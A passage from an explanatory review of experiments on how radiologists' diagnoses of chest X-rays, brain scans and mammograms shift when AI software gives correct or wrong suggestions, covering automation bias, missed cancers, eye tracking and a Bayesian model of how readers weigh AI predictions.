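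The unaided session always came first, but the order is unlikely to explain the main result. Practice should have reduced errors. If the radiologists had become more cautious over time, they would have referred more healthy patients but missed fewer cancers. Instead, both kinds of error increased, each in the direction of the AI's mistake, while the radiologists became more accurate on the patients it labelled correctly. This pattern is hard to explain except by the AI's labels.

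The set-up probably explains the high rate of false alarms without AI. The radiologists had only a frontal view and no medical history, and the experimenters had told them that all the patients were smokers aged 55 to 75. A CT scan is a natural precaution for such a patient, which may be why a false "Abnormal" seems to have been more persuasive than a false "Normal". Without AI, the radiologists correctly cleared the eight healthy patients in about 49% of readings, and the false "Abnormal" reduced the number of those correct decisions by 60% to 71%. The false "Normal" reduced the number of correct decisions about the cancers by only 18% to 31%. The comparison is rough because these are net losses and the cancers were much easier to judge.

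The evidence that keeping the AI result on file affects radiologists' decisions is weaker. Radiologists referred 86.0% of the falsely flagged patients when the result would stay on file and 80.5% when it would not. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to only about two readings out of 40. They also missed slightly more cancers when the result was kept, by about one reading in 20, but that difference could easily be chance. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists feel at legal risk when the record shows they disagreed with an AI. That is plausible, although nobody in the experiment could be sued, and the pressure might be stronger in a hospital.

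Radiologists missed these four cancers less often in the session with boxes than in the otherwise similar session without them (20.7% against 33.0%), even though none of the four had a box, because the AI had labeled them normal. Bernstein and colleagues propose that boxes on other images saved effort, leaving the radiologists more attention for the unmarked ones. But the box session always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the same X-rays for the fourth time, so they may have remembered some of the cancers or grown warier of the AI. The difference is only two or three readings, so the experiment can't show whether the boxes caused it.

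Bernstein and colleagues think the effect is probably larger in practice, because they chose images that radiologists would usually get right, which should make the radiologists hard to mislead. The radiologists did usually get the four cancers right, but they got the eight healthy patients wrong about half the time without any help.

### False aneurysms on brain scans

Very experienced readers did better in a Munich study of brain aneurysms, which are bulges in artery walls that can burst and cause dangerous bleeding. About 2% of people have one, and radiologists can look for them with MR angiography, an MRI scan that shows blood vessels. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* used 20 scans from a practice that routinely uses commercial AI software, along with the software's real output. Ten scans had at least one false mark, typically on a looping vessel or on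 the small funnel where a branch leaves an artery, and the other ten had only correct marks.

Nine radiologists read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the AI and once without. Each session mixed the two conditions, so practice could not consistently favour either. The researchers first showed the readers five correct examples to build trust, then told them to look at the AI's marks before the original images. Seeing the marks first should make it easy for the AI to influence them.

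The readers rated each artery segment from 1 (aneurysm certainly not present) to 4 (certainly present). The three least experienced readers were trainees with a year or less in neuroradiology. They gave a rating of 1 to the falsely marked segments in 19 of 30 readings (63.3%) without AI, but in only 7 (23.3%) with it. They also recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times with AI and 9 times without it. Three board-certified radiologists gave that rating in 18 readings without AI and 14 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Three specialist neuroradiologists gave it in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

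The AI also helped the trainees. The three of them found 69% of the 12 real aneurysms without it and all 12 with it, a total of 11 more detections. In this set of scans, that seems to justify 12 extra MRI recommendations on false marks. In practice, though, false marks would far outnumber real aneurysms. The researchers calculate from typical accuracy figures for this kind of software that only about one in nine positive results would be correct.

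The neuroradiologists read 23% faster with AI, so they didn't resist its mistakes by spending more time on the scans. But 30 readings from three people are too few to rule out a modest effect. Individual changes in opposite directions could also cancel out, leaving the totals equal. Two senior neuroradiologists set the reference diagnosis by consensus, and the more definitive catheter examination confirmed it in only one case, so readers with similar training were more likely to agree with it.

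A false mark can also affect a patient without changing the radiologist's mind. Some of the more experienced readers said they might, in practice, recommend follow-up for a marked finding to protect themselves legally, even if they thought an aneurysm improbable. Bernstein and colleagues offer the same explanation for the extra false alarms when the AI's result stayed on file. The neuroradiologists in Munich did not recommend follow-up more often with AI, but they faced no risk of being sued over the test scans.

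The study did not cover missed aneurysms. Many readers assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the software to miss very little, and they showed little concern about what it might overlook. A reader who confidently dismisses false marks could still search a scan less carefully when the software marks nothing.

### The same advice under a doctor's name

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether doctors would follow the same wrong advice if they thought it came from a colleague instead of an AI. The study included 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant saw eight chest X-rays, each with a short patient history, a description of the findings and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some participants read that it came from an AI model called CHEST-AI, and others that it came from an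 experienced radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson. The researchers described both as performing as well as experts.

The suggested diagnosis was right in six cases and wrong in two, with the two chosen at random for each participant. Radiologists were about 40 percentage points more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors about 38. The experiment avoids a major weakness of the Cologne one because, with random assignment, differences in case difficulty cannot explain these gaps. As in Cologne, nobody read the cases without advice, so the gaps combine the help from right advice with the harm from wrong advice.

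Labelling the advice as AI-generated made no significant difference to radiologists' accuracy. They rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they thought it came from an AI, but this did not protect them from its errors. Sánchez interprets this to mean that the problem is how clinicians handle advice under uncertainty, rather than anything specific to machines. That seems right for this kind of written advice, although a real colleague could have answered questions and expressed doubts.

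Gaube and colleagues gave each doctor wrong advice on two cases and called those who were misled both times "susceptible". Among the radiologists, 27.5% were susceptible and 28.3% rejected the wrong advice both times, so radiologists accepted the wrong advice almost exactly half the time. But if every radiologist had the same 50% chance of being misled in each case, about a quarter would be misled both times and a quarter neither time, which is close to the observed split. Two wrong suggestions per person are too few to identify a distinct group of easily misled radiologists, and none of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted who would be susceptible.

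Participants said whether they agreed with the suggested diagnosis, and anyone who rejected a wrong one counted as correct, even if the alternative they proposed was also wrong. Their real accuracy with wrong advice may therefore have been lower. The sample was young for a study of experts, with about two-thirds of the radiologists aged 25 to 34, and it included doctors still in specialist training.

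Wrong advice was much more convincing on some X-rays than on others. Two of the X-rays with large gaps in accuracy required readers to check behind the heart or at the very top of the lungs, where radiologists often miss disease. When the advice pointed to something else, many readers apparently did not look there, or looked and saw nothing.

### Why the experts' results differ

The neuroradiologists in Munich may have done better partly because they could prove the AI wrong. A reader who suspects that a marked bulge is only a looping vessel can check by following the vessel from one slice of the scan to the next. A frontal chest X-ray flattens ribs, blood vessels and lung tissue into one image, so a faint shadow may remain ambiguous however long a radiologist looks at it. This would explain why false alarms stayed at about 80% in Rhode Island even when a box showed where the supposed abnormality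 was. A mark helps readers reject a false alarm only if the image contains enough information to settle the question.

The direction of the AI's mistake may also matter. The Munich experts saw only false-positive suggestions, and the Cologne experts followed too-high categories much less than beginners did. Both results would make sense if experience mainly helps radiologists recognise harmless features that look suspicious. Experts could still be vulnerable to a suggestion that a cancer is benign, because to reject it they have to find or correctly judge something the AI has classed as harmless. The Rhode Island results fit this explanation less well because false alarms rose there too, but those radiologists were reading a much less informative image.

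Part of the difference could also come from how the researchers measured the effect. In Munich, the neuroradiologists failed to dismiss a false mark completely in 11 of 30 readings with AI (37%), but they had been doubtful about the same number of segments when they saw no marks. Without the unaided session, the 37% would have looked like automation bias. The Cologne study had no such baseline for its experts, and they might have made some of their errors without AI too.

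The experiments also involved different experts doing different tasks. Those in Munich specialised in the type of scan they were reading. In Rhode Island, the researchers recruited six radiologists with 1 to 14 years' experience, analysed five of them, and did not report results by seniority. Even if all five count as experts, the three experiments tested only 13 experts in total, so one unusually careful neuroradiologist or a couple of ambiguous mammograms could account for a good part of the contrast.

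## Cancers that the software fails to mark

When software fails to mark a cancer, the reader sees no prompts, or prompts only in the wrong places, just as on many healthy women's mammograms, so the prompts don't reveal the mistake. To catch the cancer, the reader has to search as thoroughly as they would without the software, and then act on a suspicion that the software does not support.

A missing prompt is less explicit than the false "Normal" labels that made radiologists miss cancers in Bernstein and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, but readers can still take it to mean that no cancer is present.

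### Overlooking a lesion, or explaining it away

A missing prompt can lead to a missed cancer in two ways, both proposed by Alberdi and colleagues in 2004. The reader may search less, perhaps stopping early because the software found nothing, and never notice the lesion. Or the reader may notice the lesion, be unsure about it, and decide it is harmless because the software did not mark it. A more thorough search would help in the first case but not in the second, because the reader has already seen the lesion.

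Eye-tracking cameras, which record where a reader's gaze rests, can help tell these apart. Researchers traditionally sort missed lesions into three kinds. In a search error, the reader's eyes never land on or near the lesion. In a recognition error, they land there but quickly move on. In a decision error, they linger there, but the reader still does not report the lesion.

Wolfe, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *What do experts look at and what do experts find*, tracked the eyes of 17 radiologists as they looked for masses in 80 mammograms without any AI. In about a quarter of the misses, the radiologist never looked at the mass (a search error). In another quarter they looked at it for less than half a second (a recognition error), and in the rest they looked at it for longer (a decision error). Radiologists can look at something without noticing it. In an experiment that Wolfe and colleagues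 cite, 83% of radiologists searching a lung scan for small nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla about 48 times the size of an average nodule. Most of those who missed it had looked at it or close to it.

The three kinds of error match the two routes only roughly, because a reader who looks at a lesion for a long time may have considered and dismissed it, or may have been thinking about something else. But if radiologists working alone look at most of the cancers they miss, a missing prompt could often affect their judgement as well as their search.

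### The London experiments

In the British CAD trial, the software made no significant difference to readers' average sensitivity or specificity. Alberdi and colleagues, at City University in London, wanted to know how often readers fail when the software fails. The trial included only about 16 cancers that CAD had missed, too few to reveal much about this.

The researchers put together a new set of 60 mammograms from the manufacturer's collection. Thirty showed cancer. Of these, the software had correctly marked the cancer on 10, placed prompts only in the wrong parts of the image on 11, and placed no prompts on 9. To keep readers from noticing how much worse the software performed on this set, the researchers made it resemble the sets used in the trial in other ways, including its size and the share of healthy women with false prompts.

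Twenty readers (12 radiologists, seven radiographers and a breast clinician) read the set once, with CAD. They recalled 52% of the women with cancer, compared with an average of 76% for readers using CAD in the trial. Either the software's failures had misled them or the cancers were unusually hard to see. To find out which, the researchers asked 19 other readers to read the same mammograms without CAD. They recalled 68% of the women with cancer.

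The table shows how often each group made the right decision. For the second group, the marks are those the software had made but these readers did not see.

| Mammograms | With CAD | Without CAD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers, correctly marked | 81% | 90% | −9 points |
| 11 cancers, marked only in the wrong places | 53% | 66% | −13 points |
| 9 cancers, no marks | 21% | 46% | −25 points |
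| 12 healthy women, false marks | 92% | 87% | +5 points |
| 18 healthy women, no marks | 94% | 88% | +6 points |

The groups differed most on cancers with no marks, as expected if missing prompts mislead readers. But the readers with CAD also did worse on the cancers that it had marked correctly, where it should have helped them. That 9-point difference is not statistically significant, but it suggests that these readers may have been less sensitive to begin with. The researchers could not assign readers to the groups at random, because they thought of the second experiment only after seeing the results of the first.

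A simple way to allow for this is to subtract the difference on correctly marked cancers from the difference on the others:

- Cancers with no marks: 25 − 9 = 16 points
- Cancers marked only in the wrong places: 13 − 9 = 4 points

Excluding the six cancers that were probably invisible, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with CAD and 54% without it. They recalled 55% of the wrongly marked cancers with CAD and 67% without it. The same subtraction as before reduces the drop from 21 points to 12 for unmarked cancers and from 12 points to 3 for wrongly marked ones.

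Even 12 points could be too high. Scores have little room to differ near 100%, so a group that is slightly weaker on easy cancers may be weaker by more points on hard ones. On the bell-curve scale used to calculate *d′*, the gap in skill between 90% and 81% is the same as the gap between 54% and about 38%. Missing prompts would then explain only the last 5 points, from 38% to 33%. But if the 9-point difference was just chance, missing prompts could explain the full 21.

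The numbers are also small, with only five of the visible cancers having no marks at all. The 20 readers with CAD recalled these cancers about 33 times in total, and one cancer seems to account for 16 of those recalls. The experiment is reasonable evidence that missing prompts do harm, but the size of the harm is very uncertain.

A mammogram with no prompts seems to have misled readers more than one with prompts in the wrong places. This may be due to their experience in the trial, where the software marked most mammograms. Each set of 60 included only one or two unmarked mammograms that showed cancer, along with 6 to 11 from healthy women. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked mammograms showed cancer, so readers who relied on their experience in the trial would have been too easily reassured by a lack of prompts.

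### Fewer recalls of all kinds

Readers with CAD also recalled fewer of the healthy women whose mammograms had no marks: 6%, against 12% for readers without CAD, a statistically significant difference. Part of the effect may therefore come from readers being less willing to recall any woman whose mammogram had no marks, rather than less able to recognise cancer.

The *d′* measure shows how well readers distinguish women with cancer from healthy women, separately from how readily they recall anyone. For unmarked mammograms, leaving out the probably invisible cancers, *d′* was about 1.3 without CAD and 1.1 with it, calculated from the shares of women with cancer and of healthy women whom readers recalled. By this measure, readers with CAD were nearly as good at telling the two groups apart, but they needed stronger evidence before recalling someone. They therefore missed more cancers, though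 some healthy women avoided needless tests.

Four of the probably invisible cancers had no marks. The published percentages imply that readers without CAD recalled the women with these cancers in about 28 of 76 readings, and readers with CAD in only about 5 of 80. If nobody could see the cancers, the readers without CAD must have been worried about something else, perhaps because the breasts were dense and most of the images were of poor quality. Readers with CAD presumably saw the same images but were less worried. They seem more likely to have dismissed a doubt than overlooked a lesion, although they might also have had fewer doubts because they spent less time on the images.

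Nobody told the readers which women had cancer, so they had little chance to discover that the software was less reliable than before. Ten of the 20 returned a questionnaire afterwards. Of these, four thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the trial, and eight thought the new mammograms were no harder to read. Five found the prompts more useful than before because there were fewer distracting ones, an apparent improvement that was partly the result of CAD missing cancers.

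### The same readers with and without prompts

The original trial gives a fairer comparison, because its 50 readers read each mammogram both with and without CAD, in random order. *CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008) went back to 2,889 of the readers' paper reports, in which they had marked suspicious features on a diagram and graded each from 1 to 5. The analysis covered 45 cancers that at least one reader had failed to recall. The software had correctly prompted 48 of the 82 visible features of these cancers.

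| Cancer features | Change with CAD in the chance that a reader marked the feature | Change in the chance that a reader graded it 3 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly prompted | +1.6 points | +2.0 points |
| Not correctly prompted | −4.7 points | −3.7 points |

All four changes were statistically significant. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so the trial had found no average effect. The lack of an average effect does not mean that readers ignored the prompts.

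The losses are much smaller than in the 2004 experiments, and they are better evidence of CAD's effect because each reader serves as his or her own comparison. They may understate what happens when software misses a cancer altogether, because a feature left unmarked in one view of the breast may belong to a cancer that the software marked in the other view.

These figures don't settle whether readers missed the unprompted features or noticed them and judged them less suspicious. Marks with grades of 1 or 2 became about one point rarer, as the difference between the two columns shows. This seems to favour the first route, since readers who found the features less suspicious would be expected to give more low grades. But the instructions asked readers to mark only features that seemed indicative of cancer or needed further investigation, so a reader who noticed a lesion and dismissed it would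 leave the diagram blank, just like a reader who never saw it.

Readers could look at a falsely prompted feature and still dismiss it. A false prompt made them 12.3 percentage points more likely to mark the feature, but only 4.9 points more likely to grade it 3 or higher. Alberdi and colleagues conclude that readers used prompts both to find features and to judge ones they had already found.

They also object to calling this dependence "complacency" and suggest that some of it may be inevitable with software that produces so many false prompts.

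### Eye tracking in Nottingham

Taib and colleagues, at the University of Nottingham, tested the same problem with modern AI, using the real output of a commercial product from Lunit. Of the 60 mammograms, 40 showed cancer, of which the AI had detected 26 and missed 14. The other 20 came from healthy women, and the AI had falsely marked 14 of these mammograms. The ten readers went through the whole set first without AI and then with it, and a camera tracked their eyes each time.

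Median sensitivity on the 14 cancers that the software failed to mark fell from 71% when readers worked alone to 39% with AI, or from 10 cancers to between five and six. The same people did both readings, so a difference in skill between two groups cannot explain the fall.

More surprisingly, specificity on the falsely marked mammograms rose from 21% to 39%, although readers who simply followed the marks would have recalled more of the healthy women. Hall takes this to suggest that readers' scepticism about AI marks is reasonably well calibrated. This seems generous, because the median reader still recalled eight or nine of the 14 women.

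One possible explanation is that low scores reassured readers, as they apparently did for one healthy woman with three low-scoring marks. Another is that readers were less inclined to recall anyone in the second round, whatever the AI displayed, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, as happened here. The experiment cannot rule this out because the AI round always came second. If a general drop of 18 points had affected the missed cancers too, the missing marks would account for only about 14 of the 32 points. This calculation is rough because the AI may itself have caused the drop on the falsely marked mammograms.

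The changes in eye movements were small. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eyes) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. Over a 30-second reading, that is about 13 pauses instead of 14. The average fixation was also shorter with AI, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56, but press reports disagree about which mammograms showed this change. AuntMinnie reports this for the missed cancers and Hall for the falsely marked mammograms. The abstract by Taib and colleagues supports Hall's version, as does their comment that readers gave false marks "a quicker, more superficial review".

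The researchers believe that readers overlooked lesions because they put less effort into searching. That may be part of the explanation, but one fewer pause per mammogram seems too small a change to make the median reader miss four or five cancers out of 14. It could do so only if the missing pauses were often the ones that would have fallen on the cancer, and an average rate for the whole image doesn't measure that. The readers could equally have looked at the lesions and dismissed them.

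According to the researchers, eye movements changed only when the AI was wrong. But readers cannot tell from the screen whether a missing mark is a mistake, so if it makes them relax when a woman has cancer, it should also make them relax when she is healthy. The test set had only six healthy women without false marks, which was probably too few to detect such a change in eye movements.

Readers also took longer when there were more marks, with a median of 25 seconds for mammograms with none and 34 seconds for those with four or more. Because readers can dismiss false marks, Taib and colleagues want manufacturers to concentrate on reducing missed cancers, but without increasing the number of marks. Lowering the score at which a mark appears would flag some of the missed cancers but also add false marks, so achieving both aims would require better software.

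Two editorials accompanied the study. In one, Paola Clauser, of the Medical University of Vienna, warned that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system might not notice when a software update makes it worse. The London questionnaires support her concern, since some readers did not notice a large change. Clauser recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on mammograms representative of its own patients. In the other, Nooshin Abbasi and Catherine Giess, of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, called for studies of how radiologists' behaviour changes as they gain experience with AI. The Nottingham readers had used AI very little, and with more practice they might learn what it tends to miss, or they might check it less.

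### A narrower search that found more cancers

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports another eye-tracking experiment, in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, which had a much better result. Gommers, one of the lead researchers, gives a fuller account in her doctoral thesis, *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (2026). Twelve Dutch screening radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, with and without AI. The software immediately displayed a risk category for the whole examination, and the radiologists could click a button to see marks on suspicious regions.

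| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (AUC, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect) | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Share of the breast area covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time spent looking at the cancer | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |

The changes in overall accuracy, coverage and time on the cancer were statistically significant, but those in sensitivity and specificity were not. All 12 radiologists had a higher AUC with AI. Their average reading time per mammogram was about the same with AI as without it, but it fell from 25 seconds to 20 on examinations that the software rated low risk and rose from 37 to 47 on those with its second-highest rating.

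Gommers also sorted the missed cancers by eye movements, using one second instead of half a second as the boundary between recognition and decision errors. The radiologists missed cancers in 165 readings without AI and 115 with it. Based on the published percentages, search errors fell from about 21 to 10 and recognition errors from about 50 to 24, but decision errors fell only from about 94 to 81. AI seems to have helped the radiologists notice cancers more than it helped them judge those they had already studied. This interpretation is tentative because the mix of errors did not change significantly.

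The narrower search did no obvious harm, but harm was unlikely in this experiment because the software placed none of the 75 cancers in its low-risk category and scored 0.99 for accuracy on its own. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers said that low scores probably reassured radiologists and helped them read normal cases faster. This is an advantage as long as the software gives low scores only to women without cancer.

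One of the four cancers rated intermediate risk was a mass with blurred edges in the left breast of a 50-year-old woman. Eight of the 12 radiologists recalled her when they read the mammogram without AI, but only four did with it. Five recalled her only without AI, and one only with it. Across all four intermediate-risk cancers, correct recalls fell only from 22 to 19 out of 48, so the drop in this case may have been due to chance.

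Familiarity may also have contributed to the fall in coverage. The unaided readings came from an earlier study in which the radiologists read the same 150 mammograms in three different orders, so they were seeing every image for at least the fourth time when they used AI. Gommers considers a large memory effect unlikely, partly because at least 52 days separated the AI session from the unaided one and nobody told the radiologists the diagnoses. But radiologists might well need to look at less of an image they have seen before.

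### When the Nijmegen software was wrong

Gommers's thesis describes a second experiment that deliberately included mammograms the AI had scored badly. Nine radiologists, eight of them with more than 10 years' experience in breast imaging, read another 150 mammograms in three sessions: without AI, with marks on request, and with all the AI output displayed at once. The order of the sessions was random, which avoids the main weakness of the Nottingham study and the first Nijmegen experiment.

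Nine of the cancers had scored below 43 out of 100, so the software rated them low risk and placed no marks. The percentages in the thesis correspond to these counts:

| AI output | Recalls of the nine low-scoring cancers, out of 81 readings |
|---|---|
| None | 22 (27.2%) |
| Risk category displayed, marks on request | 16 (19.8%) |
| Everything displayed at once | 10 (12.3%) |

None of the differences is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but they are in the same direction as the London and Nottingham results, and the random order makes practice or boredom an unlikely explanation. The radiologists recalled only about a quarter of these cancers without AI, so most were evidently hard to see, and sensitivity had less room to fall than in Nottingham.

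The statistical evidence is stronger when the nine cancers are combined with 39 healthy women whom the AI had scored too high. On these 48 mammograms, the radiologists' accuracy fell from 0.38 without AI to 0.23 with marks on request and 0.21 with everything displayed. All three scores are below 0.5, which means that even without AI the radiologists tended to rate the healthy women as more suspicious than the women with cancer. Both falls are statistically significant, but they combine the effects of missing marks and false marks.

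The evidence on cancers with no correct mark is still thin. Three experiments included 37 of them, with 14 that were visible in the London set, 14 in the Nottingham set and nine in the second Nijmegen set. The direction of the effect is consistent, but estimates of its size are still imprecise.

### Whether a narrower search explains both results

The benefit in the first Nijmegen experiment and the harm in the others could have a single cause. If readers have limited attention for each mammogram, AI may lead them to give more of it to marked regions and less to the rest. They would then find more of the cancers that the software marks and fewer of those it misses. Gommers and her colleagues similarly warn that lower coverage could increase the risk of missing cancers the AI does not detect.

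In the first Nijmegen experiment, radiologists covered less of the breast with the software but spent longer on the cancers, and they read examinations that it rated low risk more quickly. But covering less of an image does not necessarily mean missing more cancers. Search errors became rarer in that experiment, although this could be because the software had marked most of the cancers. Wolfe and colleagues, who studied mammograms read without AI, found no evidence that radiologists covered too little of the image when they missed a mass.

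AI does not always narrow radiologists' search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, radiologists saw boxes around suspicious areas from the start. They found the lesions sooner and looked at them longer, but they also spent more time on the whole image and covered more of the lungs. The way the software displays its findings, or the type of image, may determine whether readers use the marks instead of their own search or in addition to it.

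A change in attention also doesn't explain why the Nottingham readers recalled fewer of the healthy women whose mammograms had false marks. The marks should have drawn attention to the suspicious spots, yet readers were more willing to dismiss those spots. The case of the 50-year-old woman in Nijmegen is similar, because most of the radiologists who cleared her with AI had earlier been suspicious enough to recall her. Some may have overlooked the mass the second time, but it seems more likely that a middling risk rating made them less concerned about it.

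AI output probably influences both where readers look and how much evidence they need before they recall someone. Narrower attention may account for some of the missed cancers, but eye movements changed only slightly in Nottingham, which suggests that a good part of the harm comes from how readers judge what they see. To settle this, researchers would need to record whether readers looked at the cancers that the AI missed, and for how long. The second Nijmegen experiment recorded eye movements, and Gommers and her colleagues plan to analyse them.

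The balance between benefit and harm in practice depends on how often cancer and AI errors occur, and all these test sets had far more of both than a clinic would. Jeremy Wolfe pointed out in an editorial, quoted by Hall (2025) in *Mammography Study*, that people miss more targets when targets are rare, and only about 0.4% of women at a North American screening session have cancer. Almost every unmarked mammogram in ordinary screening is normal, so readers gain much experience that seems to justify relying on the software and very little that would warn them against it.

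In the first Nijmegen experiment, the software alone was more accurate than the radiologists were with its help. AuntMinnie quotes Wolfe as saying that "the readers could have had more faith in this AI in this situation". The software gave its highest risk rating to 59 of the 75 cancers and to none of the healthy women. Radiologists who saw that rating still failed to recall the woman in 31 of 708 readings.

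## How radiologists weigh an AI prediction against their own reading

Radiologists who clear a woman despite a correct high-risk AI rating may be showing automation neglect. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) also found signs of automation neglect in an experiment with 227 radiologists, the largest group in any study described so far. On average, these radiologists gave the AI's predictions less weight than their own judgement, but seeing the predictions still made some of their diagnoses worse.

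### Four ways to read the same X-ray

The researchers used chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's hospital system. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, and the researchers varied whether they also saw the patient's clinical history, the AI's predictions, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, an academic system called CheXpert trained on about 224,000 X-rays, used only the image and gave a probability for each possible finding. The radiologists gave their own probabilities on a slider and decided whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Before starting, they read about the AI's accuracy and saw its output for 50 example X-rays.

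The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity and an abnormality of the heart or the area around it. In airspace opacity, part of the lung looks white because something other than air has filled it.

Of the 227 radiologists, 159 saw each patient only once. Another 33, in Vietnam, read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without AI and then again with it. To work out how much weight each radiologist gave the AI, the researchers needed two estimates by the same person for the same patient, which they had only for the 68 radiologists in the last two groups.

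Most of these findings have no definitive test, so the researchers used expert opinion as the standard. Five chest specialists at Mount Sinai in New York, each with at least ten years' experience, gave a probability for every finding after seeing the X-ray and the history. A finding counted as present if the average of their probabilities was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with the specialists, who could all be wrong about the same patient.

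### Accurate predictions that did not help on average

By this standard the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, and the researchers estimate that an ideal combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's own estimate would have reached 0.88.

The finding that the AI beat 78% of the radiologists depends heavily on the standard used. For about 30% of the judgements, the five specialists' average was too close to 50%, or their opinions too scattered, to place it confidently on either side. When the researchers left those judgements out, the AI beat 61% of the radiologists. When they replaced the specialists' average with that of the other participants, who had also seen the patient's history, it beat only 43%. The participants may share habits that the specialists don't have, so their average is not obviously a better standard, but these results make the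 AI's superiority less certain.

Without AI assistance, radiologists' estimates differed from the AI's predictions by an average of 21 percentage points. Seeing the predictions reduced this difference by about 4 points but did not bring the estimates closer to the diagnostic standard. The average distance from that standard was 22.6 points without AI or clinical history. The AI increased this distance by 0.3 points, well within the range of chance, while clinical history reduced it by about 0.9 points, a small but statistically significant improvement.

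Under other scoring standards for the same experiment, the AI's average effect ranged from an improvement of 0.6 points to a decline of 1.9 points. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, scored the same experiment by counting right and wrong answers across 15 findings, and found accuracy of 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. None of these results is close to the gain one would expect from an assistant that outperforms most of the people it assists.

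Gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out in the average. Radiologists who saw the AI's prediction did better than those who didn't when it put the probability of a finding below 20%, but worse when the probability was in the middle of the range. The AI rarely gave a probability above 80%, so the experiment provides little evidence about how radiologists respond to such predictions.

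Agarwal and colleagues also report that the AI helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that a finding was absent. Part of this pattern could be chance, because extreme estimates tend to drift back towards the average on a second reading even without AI. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed 140 of the same radiologists in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* and showed that this drift can create a false link between a radiologist's unaided performance and the benefit from AI. The pattern based on the AI's confidence does not have this problem, because the cases were sorted without using the radiologists' answers.

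### The updating equation

More information should never make an ideal reasoner's decisions worse on average, because he or she could always ignore it. Since the radiologists did worse when the AI was uncertain, they must have been combining its predictions with their own view incorrectly. Agarwal and colleagues describe the possible errors with an equation that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980. In words:

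log(final odds) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's output) + *d* × log(odds from the reader's own view)

The odds of a finding are the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. The likelihood ratio measures how strong the AI's evidence is. If the AI gives a certain output to 8% of patients with the disease and 80% of patients without it, the ratio is 0.1, which is fairly strong evidence against disease. Written without logarithms, the equation raises the odds and the likelihood ratio to the power of their respective weights, then multiplies the results.

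An ideal reasoner has *b* = 1 and *d* = 1, and uses the likelihood ratio that applies once the reader's own view is known. There are three ways to depart from this:

- **Automation bias** (*b* greater than *d*): the reader gives the AI's evidence more weight than his or her own.
- **Automation neglect** (*b* less than *d*): the reader gives the AI's evidence less weight than his or her own.
- **Signal dependence neglect**: the reader treats the AI's output as fresh evidence, although both are looking at the same image and may be reacting to the same shadow.

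The first two definitions compare the weights with each other. A reader with both weights at 0.5 shows neither automation bias nor automation neglect by these definitions, but reacts too weakly to all the evidence.

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, which is odds of 0.25, and the AI's output has a likelihood ratio of 0.1. If the AI's evidence is entirely new, an ideal reasoner multiplies 0.25 by 0.1 and gets odds of 0.025, or a probability of about 2.4%.

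Now suppose the AI's reassuring output rests largely on findings that had already reassured the reader. Among patients to whom this reader assigns a 20% probability of disease, that output is only twice as common in the healthy as in the sick, so its likelihood ratio is 0.5. The correct probability is then 11.1%. The table shows the probabilities that result from different weights on the AI, with the weight on the reader's own estimate kept at 1.

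| Weight on the AI (*b*) | Final estimate if the AI adds a ratio of 0.1 | Final estimate if it adds only 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.3% | 15.0% |
| 1 | 2.4% | 11.1% |
| 1.5 | 0.8% | 8.1% |

Each column assumes that the reader knows how much the AI adds. A reader with signal dependence neglect does not, and uses a ratio of 0.1 when the correct ratio is 0.5. With a weight of 1, this reader ends up at 2.4% instead of 11.1%. Giving the AI half weight raises the estimate to 7.3%, which is still too low. So a reader can give the AI too little weight in the equation and still let it move the final estimate too far.

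A radiologist can even adjust their estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have an opacity and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance, which taken alone is a mild warning. If the radiologist already thinks an opacity is likely, and the AI usually gives such patients much more than 30%, its prediction should lower the radiologist's estimate. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent of their own reading will raise the estimate instead.

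The equation can explain why uncertain predictions did harm if readers ignore the overlap. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it gave higher estimates than those who did not, whereas an ideal reasoner would have given lower ones. Automation neglect alone could not produce this result. A reader with *d* = 1 who underweights the AI but allows for the overlap adjusts in the right direction, though too little, and so never makes a worse decision than without the AI.

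### What the radiologists' weights were

The researchers estimated the weights from 11,420 pairs of estimates by the 68 radiologists who had judged the same patients with and without AI. They trained a statistical model to predict the diagnostic standard from the AI's output and the radiologist's unaided estimates, and used it to calculate how much the AI added in each case. They then compared three versions of the equation.

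| What the version assumes about readers | *b* | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| They treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own | 0.26 | 0.88 |
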